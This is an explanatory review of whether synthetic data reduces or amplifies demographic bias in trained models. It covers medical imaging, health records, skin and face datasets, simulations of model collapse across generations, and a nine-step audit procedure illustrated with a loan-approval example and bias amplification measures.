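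Moroianu and colleagues studied groups defined by sex together with race or age. They trained a generator, RoentGen-v2, on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. For each radiology report, they requested images of women and men from four racial or ethnic groups, which gave them 565,154 usable images. They then trained disease classifiers on about 66,000 real X-rays from the same hospital, with and without the synthetic ones, and tested them on real patients from five institutions.

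Mixing real and synthetic images made no significant difference for the Boston patients, with an AUC of 0.770 compared with 0.772 for real images alone, but it improved AUC on three of the four outside datasets. Training on synthetic images before real ones improved AUC on all five datasets, to 0.798 in Boston, but the gaps between groups did not always shrink.

The table compares the two-stage model with the model trained only on real images. The AUC gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between groups in how often the model labels an X-ray that shows signs of disease as having no finding.

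| Test data | Groups | AUC gap, real only | AUC gap, two-stage | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
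| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The underdiagnosis gap shrank by 15% to 23% in every comparison but often remained large. The AUC gap between groups defined by sex and race did not change in Boston, and the gap by sex and age widened on PadChest. The confidence intervals for the AUC gaps overlap in all six rows, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Asian women in the Boston data were the only group whose AUC did not improve significantly. The generator was trained on 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, the fewest of any group, compared with 45,102 of White patients. Its images of Asian patients also failed an automatic check that they matched the requested race more often, so the final dataset contained about 98,000 of them, compared with about 156,000 for each other group.

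When a gap narrows, it matters whether results improve for the worse-off group or worsen for the better-off group. In the FairGen study of medical images, Li and colleagues found that one gap between women and men narrowed mainly because the AUC for men, the worse-off group, rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

### Hospital records

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, generated records of Black intensive-care patients with sepsis until the training data had as many Black as White patients. Their GAN learned from both groups, so it could use patterns the groups share. A random forest then predicted whether a patient's last blood lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold.

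On real patients, the AUC rose from 0.569 to 0.620 for Black patients and fell from 0.652 to 0.643 for White patients. The gap narrowed from 0.083 to 0.025, mostly because predictions improved for Black patients. An AUC of 0.620 is still poor, since guessing gives 0.5. This test did not compare the GAN with SMOTE or duplicated records, so a simpler method might have worked as well.

In a second experiment, which is harder to interpret, the researchers removed 80% of the female patients' data, trained the GAN on the rest, and used a neural network to predict later measurements for women. The median error was 4.78 with the reduced data, 3.29 with all the real data, and 2.87 with real and synthetic data together.

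The reduced data may have been too weak a baseline. The network trained on them had an average error of 32.7 for blood sodium, which usually stays between about 135 and 145. Always predicting 140 would have been far more accurate. The network had apparently not trained enough to learn even typical values, so extra records of almost any kind might have helped.

### Skin images

In trials on skin images, the gains for dark skin sometimes came with losses for lighter skin. Munia and Imran (2025), in *DermDiff*, generated 60,000 skin images, divided equally between three skin tones and between benign and malignant cases. They compared a classifier trained on real and synthetic images with classifiers trained on two real collections. These are the AUCs on three of their test sets:

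| Test set | Training data | Lighter skin | Brown skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| | ISIC | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Atlas, clinical photographs | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | ISIC | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ISIC-2018 | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
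| | ISIC | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | Real and synthetic | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

On DDI, synthetic images helped with all three skin tones, but the AUC for darker skin was still close to that of random guessing. On ISIC-2018, the classifier trained with synthetic images was much worse for lighter and brown skin. The perfect scores for darker skin are probably due to there being very few images.

DDI comes with skin-tone labels, but a model estimated skin tone in the other two test sets, Atlas and ISIC-2018. When the researchers checked versions of that model on DDI, they correctly classified only 40% to 57% of the images of darker skin. The skin-tone breakdowns for Atlas and ISIC-2018 are therefore less reliable.

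In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) added 808 synthetic images of dark skin to 17,728 real images, of which 1,407 showed dark skin. Accuracy at classifying lesions rose from 85.45% to 92.14%, but AUC fell from 0.9765 to 0.9480. They tested the model trained without synthetic images on real images, and the model trained with them on a mixture of real and synthetic images, so the results don't show whether the synthetic images helped.

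Shabu and colleagues did not report results by skin tone, so the trial cannot show whether bias fell. Adding synthetic images did help a model outline lesions in real images, raising its overlap with the correct outline from 0.82 to 0.85. The generator had trained on all 1,407 dark-skin images before the researchers split the data for classification, which risks the same kind of leakage as oversampling before a split.

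### Balanced faces

*SynthFaces* is a dataset of pictures of invented people, intended to represent races, age groups and sexes equally. A network produces numerical descriptions of faces for a requested race, age and sex, and an existing model, Arc2Face, turns the descriptions into pictures. The researchers request each category equally often.

Several vision-language models then flag pictures that don't match their labels or have visible faults, and another filter removes faces that are too similar. These steps cut the number of invented people from about 28,000 to 15,000 and made the age distribution less even. The finished dataset has 150,000 images, about ten per person.

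For face recognition, *SynthFaces* compared a model trained on a separate set of 500,000 generated images with models trained on two other datasets. It set each model to accept as matches 0.1% of pairs that show different people, then measured how often the model missed pairs that show the same person. The table gives the highest ratio of any racial group's miss rate to the overall miss rate, averaged over five tests. A ratio of 1 means the group's miss rate equals the overall rate.

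| Training faces | Highest ratio for any race | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 76.4% |
| HyperFace | 1.28 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 93.5% |

The model with the most equal results was also the least accurate, and the ratio makes inaccurate models look better. No group's miss rate can exceed 100%, so if a model misses 80% of genuine matches overall, no group's ratio can exceed 1.25. If it misses 10%, the ratio can reach 10. On another test with equal numbers of faces by race and sex, the SynthFaces model also had the smallest accuracy gap, 0.043 compared with 0.068 and 0.087, but accuracy gaps also tend to shrink as a model's accuracy falls toward chance.

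The experiment did not test adding SynthFaces to real photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that most synthetic datasets, used alone, produced worse recognition than real data for all four groups tested (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). With every dataset, recognition was still better for Caucasian faces than for the others.

Groups with equal numbers of images can still differ in variety. Before filtering, near-duplicates in SynthFaces were concentrated in combinations of race and age that were rare in the generator's training data. The researchers removed many of them, but warn that faces from some groups may still be less varied or less realistic because Arc2Face was trained on too few examples from those groups.

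The researchers also used another image generator, Flux.2, to produce 1,000 faces with a generic prompt and 1,000 with prompts that rotated through the demographic categories. The second set was much better balanced, but its faces were more alike. The average distance from each face to its most similar neighbour was 0.201, compared with 0.257 in the first set. A recognition model trained on many similar faces from one group may not learn to tell real members of that group apart.

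### Where the gains come from

The CT generator was trained on scans from hundreds of patients who were not in the classifier's training data, so its images could add new information. But RoentGen-v2 was trained on the same hospital's training X-rays as its classifiers, so its gains probably did not come from additional patients.

Those gains could have come from Stable Diffusion's earlier training on general images, from the pretrained classifiers that filtered its output, or from the extra training itself. The baseline started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, while the two-stage model first trained on 565,154 X-ray images. Pretraining a classifier for the same length of time on repeated and slightly altered real X-rays would help separate these explanations.

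The choice of generator has a measurable but modest effect. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their X-ray generator, CompDiff, with RoentGen-v2. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images had an average AUC on real X-rays about 0.01 higher than those trained only on RoentGen-v2's. When the classifiers were then also trained on real images, those that had started with CompDiff's images did better in 40 of 48 set-ups on each of two test sets. For the racial group that RoentGen-v2 served worst, CompDiff did better in 87.5% of comparisons.

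The value of synthetic data also depends on how much real data is available. In the RoentGen-v2 trial, two-stage training with fewer than 10,000 of the real X-rays matched or exceeded the AUC of a model trained on all 66,000. A hospital with few labelled scans could therefore benefit more than one with many, if it can get a generator trained elsewhere. It would still need enough real scans of each group to check the result.

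### Using synthetic images to detect bias

Synthetic images might also make tests on small groups more precise. In the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues took classifiers trained on real data and compared their results on a test set of 71,037 synthetic slices, a small real test set of 16,761 slices, and a large real test set of 71,037.

Seven groups ranked in the same order by MCC on the synthetic slices as on the large real test set, a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real test set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small set, the average error in MCC was 0.081 with synthetic slices and 0.183 with real ones. For larger groups, the real slices gave the smaller error, 0.070 compared with 0.178.

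The generator had trained on many of the test patients, which inflated this result. A hospital with only a small test set could not train a generator on patients whose data it lacks.

The CompDiff study avoided this problem by comparing estimates with a separate set of real X-rays that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on. In the nine rarest combinations of age, sex and race, the average error in AUC was 0.023 with synthetic images and 0.074 with a small real test set. In the nine most common combinations, the error was lower with real images, at 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic ones.

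For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the classifier's AUC was 0.878 on 51 real images, 0.777 on synthetic images and 0.783 on the larger reference set. The estimate from the small real sample was therefore too high. These estimates are for a single classifier. The synthetic images were less reliable for estimating underdiagnosis, where the overall rate was off by 0.097.

An audit with synthetic images works only if the images show the groups that the developer requested. In the CT study, a separate classifier identified the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of synthetic slices, compared with 20% expected from guessing. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) reports that requesting darker skin types did not produce progressively darker skin. A classifier that fails on dark skin could pass an audit with such images, because those labelled as dark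 skin may not look much darker than the others.

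## Simulations of repeated training on generated data

A trial with one round of augmentation cannot show what happens when synthetic data are used to train another generator. This can occur when a developer publishes generated examples, or stores them unmarked alongside real ones, and someone later trains on the mixture. Researchers simulate these loops because a real one could take years to observe.

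Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse, the loss of quality that repeated training on generated data can cause. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. Some refer to rising average error on real data, others to shrinking variety or the disappearance of rare cases. The disappearance of rare cases matters most for small social groups, and it can happen while average error stays low.

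### How a small group can vanish by chance

Suppose 3 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are refugees. A generator learns the proportions exactly and draws 1,000 synthetic applicants, who replace the originals. On average it draws 3 refugees, but about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) it draws none. The next generator then has no refugees to learn from, so no later generation will include any.

If the lender keeps repeating this, the chance that refugees have disappeared is about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten. The average across runs is still three, because the group has grown to about seven in the runs where it survives all ten rounds. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the general result for rare words. A word's expected share never changes, but a batch of M words omits it with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, where p is its share. Biologists use the same mathematics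 to describe how rare genes die out.

Larger groups rarely vanish this way, but their numbers drift. After ten rounds, the loan table's 40 approved applicants in group B would almost certainly not have disappeared, but their number would typically be about 20 higher or lower.

Real generators do not copy proportions exactly. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), two small neural networks gave some probability to items they had never seen. They therefore lost variety more slowly than chance alone would predict, but also kept false items in the data. Other generators favour the majority. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on images of two digits in a 90:10 ratio. The shallowest nearly matched that ratio, while deeper ones produced too many of the common digit. Such a bias acts in the same direction every round, so it can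 add up faster than the effects of chance.

### A simulation with several feedback loops

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, use the term "model-induced distribution shift" for any change that a model causes in the data used to train its successors. They combine three kinds:

- In a fairness feedback loop, a model's predictions become the next model's labels. If a lender's model refuses self-employed people, the records used to train its replacement will contain those refusals.
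- In model collapse, a generator's output becomes the next generator's training data.
- In disparity amplification, people whom a model serves badly stop using it, so later real data contain fewer of them.

One set of experiments kept the same image generator and trained a chain of classifiers, each on labels produced by the previous one. Another set also trained a chain of generators, each on images produced by the previous one. The main versions of the experiments used no real data after the start.

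The simulations ran for 40 rounds on two datasets of digits, in which colour stood in for a social group, and for five to ten rounds on two datasets of faces. With CelebA, the classifiers predicted whether a face was labelled attractive, and the researchers compared results for women and men. With FairFace, the classifiers predicted gender, and the researchers compared results across seven races and two age bands.

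In the chain of classifiers, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15%. On the harder digit set, the statistical parity difference and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates each grew by about 0.2. FairFace accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds. On CelebA, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the first generator had already distorted the balance of labels. The face results therefore partly reflect weak generators rather than repeated training.

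In the chain of generators, the images became useless for training classifiers after about 15 rounds on the easier digits, five on the harder ones, and one to five on faces. On CelebA, the minority group's share of the images fell to zero, but the FairFace images stayed balanced between groups even as they deteriorated. The easier digits converged on a shape like an 8, which changed the balance of labels but left both colours common. The paper's subtitle, "Training on Synthetic Data Amplifies Bias", is therefore broader than its results.

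The group shares are also uncertain in later rounds, because the groups were assigned by a classifier trained on the original data that may have been unreliable on badly degraded images. Comparing each classifier with its predecessor's labels would have hidden the damage, because by that measure the chain of classifiers had nearly perfect accuracy and almost no gap in error rates.

### Algorithmic reparation

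Wyllie and colleagues tested a remedy based on algorithmic reparation, which Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Algorithmic reparation directs benefits towards people harmed by past discrimination rather than equalising a measure between groups, and it may mean abandoning a system altogether. The simulation covers only a small part of this idea by changing the mix of examples in each training batch, and the researchers do not claim that the result amounts to justice.

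Their method, STAR, draws more examples than a batch needs and takes equal numbers from every group-label cell where it can. To fill a batch of 100 from the loan table, it might draw 125 applicants, of whom about 5 would be approved members of group B. The quota for that cell is 25, so STAR takes all of them and fills the remaining places at random from the leftover applicants. Group B's share of the batch rises from 20% to about 25%, but its approved members still make up only 5% of the batch.

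In the chain of classifiers, STAR narrowed the gaps on both digit sets and CelebA. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few usable faces from most races. In the chain of generators, applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it to the classifiers. It also produced fairer but somewhat less accurate classifiers on the easier digits and CelebA. On the harder digits, however, it produced wider gaps. Drawing the same few minority examples repeatedly may expose them to more rounds of copying and mislabelling.

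### Studies with less uniform results

In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) kept all the original images and added output from up to three recent generators. They ran ten rounds on coloured digits and small photographs of objects, and four on photographs whose backgrounds often indicate what the object is. Their groups were colours and types of object, not people.

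On the digits, accuracy and the gaps between colours generally improved slightly or stayed about the same, even when the colours were uneven at the start. The change in accuracy for the worst-performing groups depended on the classifier. With VGG-19, a large image classifier, their accuracy rose when the colours started out even and fell when they did not. With AlexNet, an older design, it fell when the colours started out even and rose when they did not.

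On the small photographs, one classifier lost up to 20% of its accuracy. The gaps in true positive rates still narrowed for every classifier trained from scratch, perhaps partly because predictions got worse overall. With pretrained classifiers, accuracy and fairness both declined more often. On the third dataset, classifiers came to rely less on the background.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated a single round of training on generated data. They replaced between 20% and 100% of about 2.8 million captioned images with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They trained OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, on the resulting data and tested it on real images.

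As the share of generated images grew, the performance gap in image retrieval widened between age groups, narrowed between women and men, and stayed the same across skin tones. Half of the experiments showed no clear trend.

The researchers also trained two captioning models on a smaller dataset. They removed words that directly state gender or skin tone from the captions, then measured how much more easily a classifier could guess each trait from a model's captions than from human ones. For skin tone, replacing every picture with a synthetic one raised one model's score from 1.1 to 3.1 and left the other's at 2.2. For gender, the second model's score rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when 20% of the pictures were synthetic, then fell to 2.2 when all of them were.

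Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The real pictures were already heavily skewed, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in one annotated set, so adding biased synthetic pictures may have changed little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which could stop a model from learning features linked to gender or age. The researchers did not test either explanation separately. Any reduction in bias caused by blurred faces could disappear with a better image generator.

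### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect bias:

| Study | Rounds | Real data | Main groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyllie and colleagues | 5 to 40 | None after the start in the main tests, half in others | Colours, sexes, races, ages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 10 | All kept | Colours, types of object |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 20% to 100% of pictures replaced, human captions kept | Sexes, ages, skin tones, ethnic groups |

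Keeping real data has the clearest effect. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of models on stories, molecules and faces. Error on real data rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or rose much more slowly when the output accumulated alongside the real data.

They also prove a version of this for linear regression. When each round's generated data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of the first. When the generated data is added to the earlier data instead, round n adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

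That guarantee covers random error but not a generator's consistent bias towards the majority. Suppose group B starts at 20% of the loan table, each generator cuts the odds of drawing someone from group B by 10%, and each round produces 1,000 applicants. One design from *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the third in the table below, adds only the latest batch to the original data.

| Training data for the next round | Group B after one round | After ten rounds |
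|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Real data and all synthetic batches | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Real data and latest synthetic batch | 19.2% | 18.5% |

Accumulation slows the decline but does not stop it. The third design levels off near 18.5%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

A generator can also lose detail while its average error stays low. In the face experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, images from the accumulating chain still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. A rare group could disappear from a generator's output in the same way, even though its original records remain in the training data.

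In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained chest X-ray generators on synthetic images alone. By the fourth generation, men's share of the generated images had risen from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered around 60. When half of the training images were real, men's share was 52.6%. The error in the age distribution did not fall steadily as the share of real images increased. It was 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with 25% and 7.6 with 75%.

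Generating more synthetic images did not restore the balance. Men made up 74% of the output whether the number of images stayed fixed or grew fivefold. The result with a fixed number of images is about five points above the 70% in the main experiment, so small differences between these runs may mean little.

Filtering can help or harm, depending on what it compares the output with. He and colleagues kept the synthetic examples closest to the real data and favoured unusual real ones. With 25% real data, this improved image quality by 40% by the fourth generation. Zhang and colleagues had people remove obvious fakes, and also dropped images their models were uncertain about. The second rule could remove images of members of a group that the classifier has not learned to recognise.

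Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that filtering synthetic data can speed up collapse when the reference data are incomplete. For example, a hospital with few Asian patients might reject realistic synthetic records of Asian patients because they do not resemble its own. In their experiments, combining reference information from several institutions, without sharing raw records, reduced the loss of variety.

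Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies use different measures, and group shares, error gaps and worst-group accuracy can move in different directions. Proskurina and colleagues retrained a language model for five rounds on biographies it had generated. With one prompting method, its gender-gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. With another, the score ended at 13.5, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

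### One round with all the real data kept

Most augmentation adds one synthetic batch to a real dataset and discards nothing, so the most alarming results do not apply to it. No group can vanish from the training data because its real records remain, and random errors cannot build up because there is only one round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that even a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the data come from a model with a stable source.

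A generator's consistent biases do carry over, since they appear in the first batch. In the example above, one round lowers group B's share from 20% to 19.2%. The drop would be larger if the lender added several synthetic applicants for every real one.

Label feedback can also begin in a single round. If the lender uses its old approval model to label synthetic applicants, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes. Keeping the real records limits this effect but does not remove it, especially if most of group B's records are synthetic.

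He and colleagues included a test close to ordinary augmentation. They compared classifiers trained on 1,000 real X-rays with classifiers trained on 1,000 real and 4,000 synthetic X-rays. Detection improved slightly for some diseases and worsened for others. They compared results by disease rather than by patient group, so the test does not show whether augmentation made the classifiers more or less fair. The trials that compared patient groups directly, such as those on chest X-rays, are better evidence about fairness than simulations of 40 rounds.

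A developer can unintentionally start a second round by training a new generator on last year's augmented dataset. He et al. and Wyllie et al. both recommend recording where data came from. If every synthetic record carries a permanent mark, the developer can train each new generator on only the real records.

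## How to compare groups before and after synthesis

Most of the studies so far examined one or two stages of synthesis, such as the mix of people in the synthetic data or the errors of a finished model. A developer deciding whether to use a synthetic dataset needs to check every stage, because a fault in one may not show up in the next. The table lists nine steps in order.

| Step | What to measure | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
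|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the purpose, groups and tolerances | The largest change in each measure that the developer will accept | Picking a favourable measure after seeing the results | Tolerances that are too loose |
| 2. Set aside real test data | The number of people in each group-label cell of the test set | Leakage of test records into the synthetic data | Skews that the training and test data share |
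| 3. Audit the source | Group shares against the population, and outcome rates by group | Skews that existed before synthesis | Wrong labels |
| 4. Compare composition | Group shares, outcome rates and cell counts | Groups that shrink or lose their approved members | Unrealistic records in a cell of the right size |
| 5. Compare features within each group | Distances between distributions, links between columns, and variety | Stereotyped, contradictory or near-identical records | Errors copied from the source |
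| 6. Check labels | How often reviewers disagree with the labels in each cell | Synthetic records with the wrong label | Prejudices that reviewers share with the original labellers |
| 7. Train comparable models | Models trained on real, reweighted and augmented data | Gains that come from rebalancing alone | Effects that appear only with other classifiers |
| 8. Test on real people by group | True and false positive rates and approval rates, with margins of error | Harm to one group that overall accuracy hides | Harm that biased test labels hide |
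| 9. Repeat with new generator runs | The spread of the results | A lucky or unlucky run | Uncertainty from a small test set |

The procedure works only if the records state each person's group.

### Before generating any data

The lender should first write down its purpose, including whether synthetic approval rates are meant to match the source data or a corrected target. It should also name the groups in advance, including combinations such as older women in group B, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find a gap.

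No single set of tolerances suits every use. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* reports that, after working with data protection officers and lawyers, researchers concluded that no metric threshold could certify synthetic data as compliant with privacy rules. Fairness tolerances probably depend on the use in the same way. It helps to express them as numbers of people. For example, if the true positive rate in group B falls by 0.05, the model misses one more of every 20 qualified applicants in that group.

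Suppose the lender sets aside 30% of the loan table as a test set, drawn at random within each group-label cell. The test set has 240 people from group A and 60 from group B, and 12 of those 60 were approved. The lender trains the generator only on the other 700 records.

A randomly split test set shares any faults in how the lender collected its data. In *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a position paper on simulated patients, Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026) call for tests on independent real-world data, matched to the intended use and its level of risk. For the lender, that could mean testing on applicants from a later year or another branch.

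The source audit covers the 700 training records. In these records, 280 of 560 people in group A and 28 of 140 in group B were approved, so the statistical parity difference is still −0.30. If the lender skips this audit, it may later blame the generator for a gap that was already in the training data.

### Composition

A synthetic table can match the original's totals even when its cell counts are wrong. Suppose a synthetic copy of the full loan table has 420 approvals and 380 refusals in group A, and 20 approvals and 180 refusals in group B. Group B still makes up 20% of the table, and the overall approval rate is still 44%. But group B's approval rate has halved to 10%, and the difference between the groups has widened to −0.425. The lender therefore has to compare all four cells, either as counts or with a measure such as the log disparity.

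### Bias amplification

Bias amplification measures reduce this comparison to one number. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, devised an early one for models that label photographs with an activity and the sex of the person doing it. They start with each group's share of an outcome:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of examples with outcome o and group g, and the sum runs over all groups. Women were 66% of the people shown cooking in the training data and 84% in a model's predictions for new photographs, an amplification of 0.18. The overall score averages such changes over all activities, but counts a group only if its share in the training data is above 1 divided by the number of groups. Across 212 activities, the average was 0.050.

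Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the score can have the wrong sign when groups differ in size. In one of their examples, 30 of 90 people in the first group have the positive label, compared with 20 of 30 in the second. The label is twice as common in the second group, but the older measure links it to the first, which is larger and supplies 30 of the 50 positives. If a model gives the positive label to everyone in the second group and nobody in the first, it exaggerates the difference as far as possible. Yet the score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

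Their own measure compares rates within each group:

amplification = average of s × [P(predicted outcome | group) − P(actual outcome | group)]

The sign s is +1 if the outcome is more common in that group than overall, and −1 if it is less common. In the example, the second group's rate rises from 0.67 to 1 and the first group's falls from 0.33 to 0. Each change widens the original difference by 0.33, so the score is +0.33.

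A lender can calculate the directional score for synthetic data by using synthetic records in place of predictions. With two groups and one outcome, the score is half the increase in the approval gap. For the copy with 20 approvals in group B, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.425, so the score is about 0.06. Doubling group B's records without changing either group's approval rate would give a directional score of zero. The older measure would give −0.08, because group A's share of approvals would fall from 91% to 83%.

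The directional measure also has a second form, which starts from the outcome and measures how often each group appears. Wang and Russakovsky used both forms to re-examine a finding that a model had strengthened the link between men and keyboards. They found that the model labelled keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, and that the link grew because it too often labelled people near keyboards as men. The second form matters for synthetic tables when the generator assigns the group, as SMOTE-NC can when it labels approved applicants as members of group A.

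*DPA* (2024) also measures both directions, but by how well a separate model can predict the outcome from the group, or the group from the outcome.

All these measures treat the source data as the standard, so a score of zero means only that the data or model is no more skewed than its source. On COMPAS risk scores, for example, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no bias amplification at nearly every threshold, but a large gap in false positive rates between two racial groups at every realistic threshold.

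### Features and variety within each group

A synthetic cell can have the right number of records but the wrong mix of characteristics. Within each cell, the lender can compare the real and synthetic distributions of each categorical column by total variation distance. For numerical columns, Recasens and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

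To check the links between columns, they calculate the strength of association between every pair of columns in each dataset, then average the absolute differences:

distance = 2 / (d(d − 1)) × Σ |real association − synthetic association|

where d is the number of columns and the sum covers every pair. An average can hide an important loss. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, so if the association between income and approval fell from 0.6 to 0 and nothing else changed, the distance would be only 0.006. The lender should therefore also list the largest changes, and calculate them separately for each group.

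*On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records* (Achterberg, Haas and Spruit, 2024) recommends training a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones. The classifier can detect unrealistic combinations of several columns that pairwise comparisons miss. But with only 28 real approved applicants in group B, it may fail to tell them apart because it has too few examples to learn from. A generator that copied its training records would also pass this test.

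The lender should also check separately whether the synthetic records cover the variety in the real ones. Precision is the share of synthetic records that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real records that have synthetic ones close by. Low recall in group B would mean that some kinds of people in it have no similar synthetic records. A generator that copied all 28 people exactly would score perfectly on both measures, so the lender should count exact copies too.

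Chance affects all these distances more in small cells. If the share of homeowners differs by eight percentage points between the 28 real approved applicants and 28 synthetic ones, that is weak evidence of a faulty generator.

### Labels

The lender can check labels by giving loan officers a mixture of real and synthetic applications, with the decisions and the applicants' groups removed, and asking them to decide each case. If they refuse synthetic "approved" applicants much more often than real "approved" applicants, the generator has probably given the label to the wrong kinds of people. The real applications provide a baseline, which is needed because loan officers also disagree with each other.

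This review cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender needs evidence that doesn't come from its own decisions, such as records of how the same people repaid other lenders. If none exists, the audit should record the labels as unverified.

### Comparable models

The lender trains at least three models to separate the effect of synthetic records from the effect of balance. The first uses the 700 real records unchanged. The second counts each of the 28 approved applicants in group B four times, so that approvals and refusals in the group carry equal weight. The third instead adds 84 synthetic approvals to group B, which also brings it to 112 approvals and 112 refusals. All three should use the same type of classifier and get the same amount of tuning on real validation data.

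Many audits leave out this comparison. In *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs*, Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues (2023) train their models on synthetic data alone and use real data only for validation and testing. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer added the same synthetic records to real training data.

### Uncertainty in a small group

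Every rate in the audit is an estimate. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Group B's approval rate of 0.20 comes from 200 people, so its margin of error is about 0.055. If a generator trained on those people produced 10,000 synthetic members of group B, the same formula would give a margin of 0.008. That margin would be too small, because the lender would still have information about only 200 people, just as if it had photocopied each application 50 times.

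The smaller margin is still useful for checking whether the generator reproduced the table it was meant to copy. Suppose the approval rate among the 10,000 synthetic records is 0.215. Its gap of 0.015 from the table's rate is nearly four times the standard error of 0.004, so the generator has almost certainly departed from the table. But the gap is well within the uncertainty about the population rate, and the synthetic rate could be closer to that rate than the table's is.

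The test set is the weakest point because it has only 12 approved applicants from group B. If a model identifies six of them, its true positive rate is 0.50 with a margin of error of about 0.28, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.78. To reduce the margin to 0.10, the lender would need 96 approved applicants from group B, or about 480 people from that group in the test set.

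Comparing two models on the same people is somewhat more sensitive, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Even so, if the first model identifies six of the 12, the second would have to identify all 12 for the improvement to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. If it identified five more and lost none, the result would fall just short of significance.

The lender can test on all 40 approved applicants by rotating the split so that each is in the test set once. It must retrain the generator on each new training set. If the combined results are as precise as those from a single test on 40 people, the margin falls to about 0.155.

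### Repeated runs

Random choices in training add another kind of uncertainty. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image classifiers five times each on photographs of celebrities. The classifiers ranked consistently by average precision, a measure of predictive performance, but their fairness scores varied too much between runs to show which was fairest. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed from prominent machine learning conferences, 25 reported fairness results without error bars.

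In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) ran each of five generators 150 times on health data after setting aside a fifth of the records. BayesBoost, which models the links between columns and generates extra records for under-represented people, preserved fairness best, while the deep generators often made it worse. However, one of the two source datasets was itself synthetic, so the tests on it did not involve real patients.

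Extra runs cannot make up for a small test set. If group B's true positive rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.025. But if every run uses the same 12 approved applicants, the margin of error from that small sample is still 0.28.

### Testing many groups

Two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands make 40 combinations. If a lender tests each one at the 5% level and the results are independent, it should expect two false alarms, with an 87% chance of at least one, even if the model treats every group equally.

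Reporting only the gap between the best and worst groups has the same problem. Suppose each of the 40 groups has 25 qualified people in the test set, and the model's real true positive rate is 0.50 for all of them. The highest and lowest measured rates would still typically differ by about 0.4.

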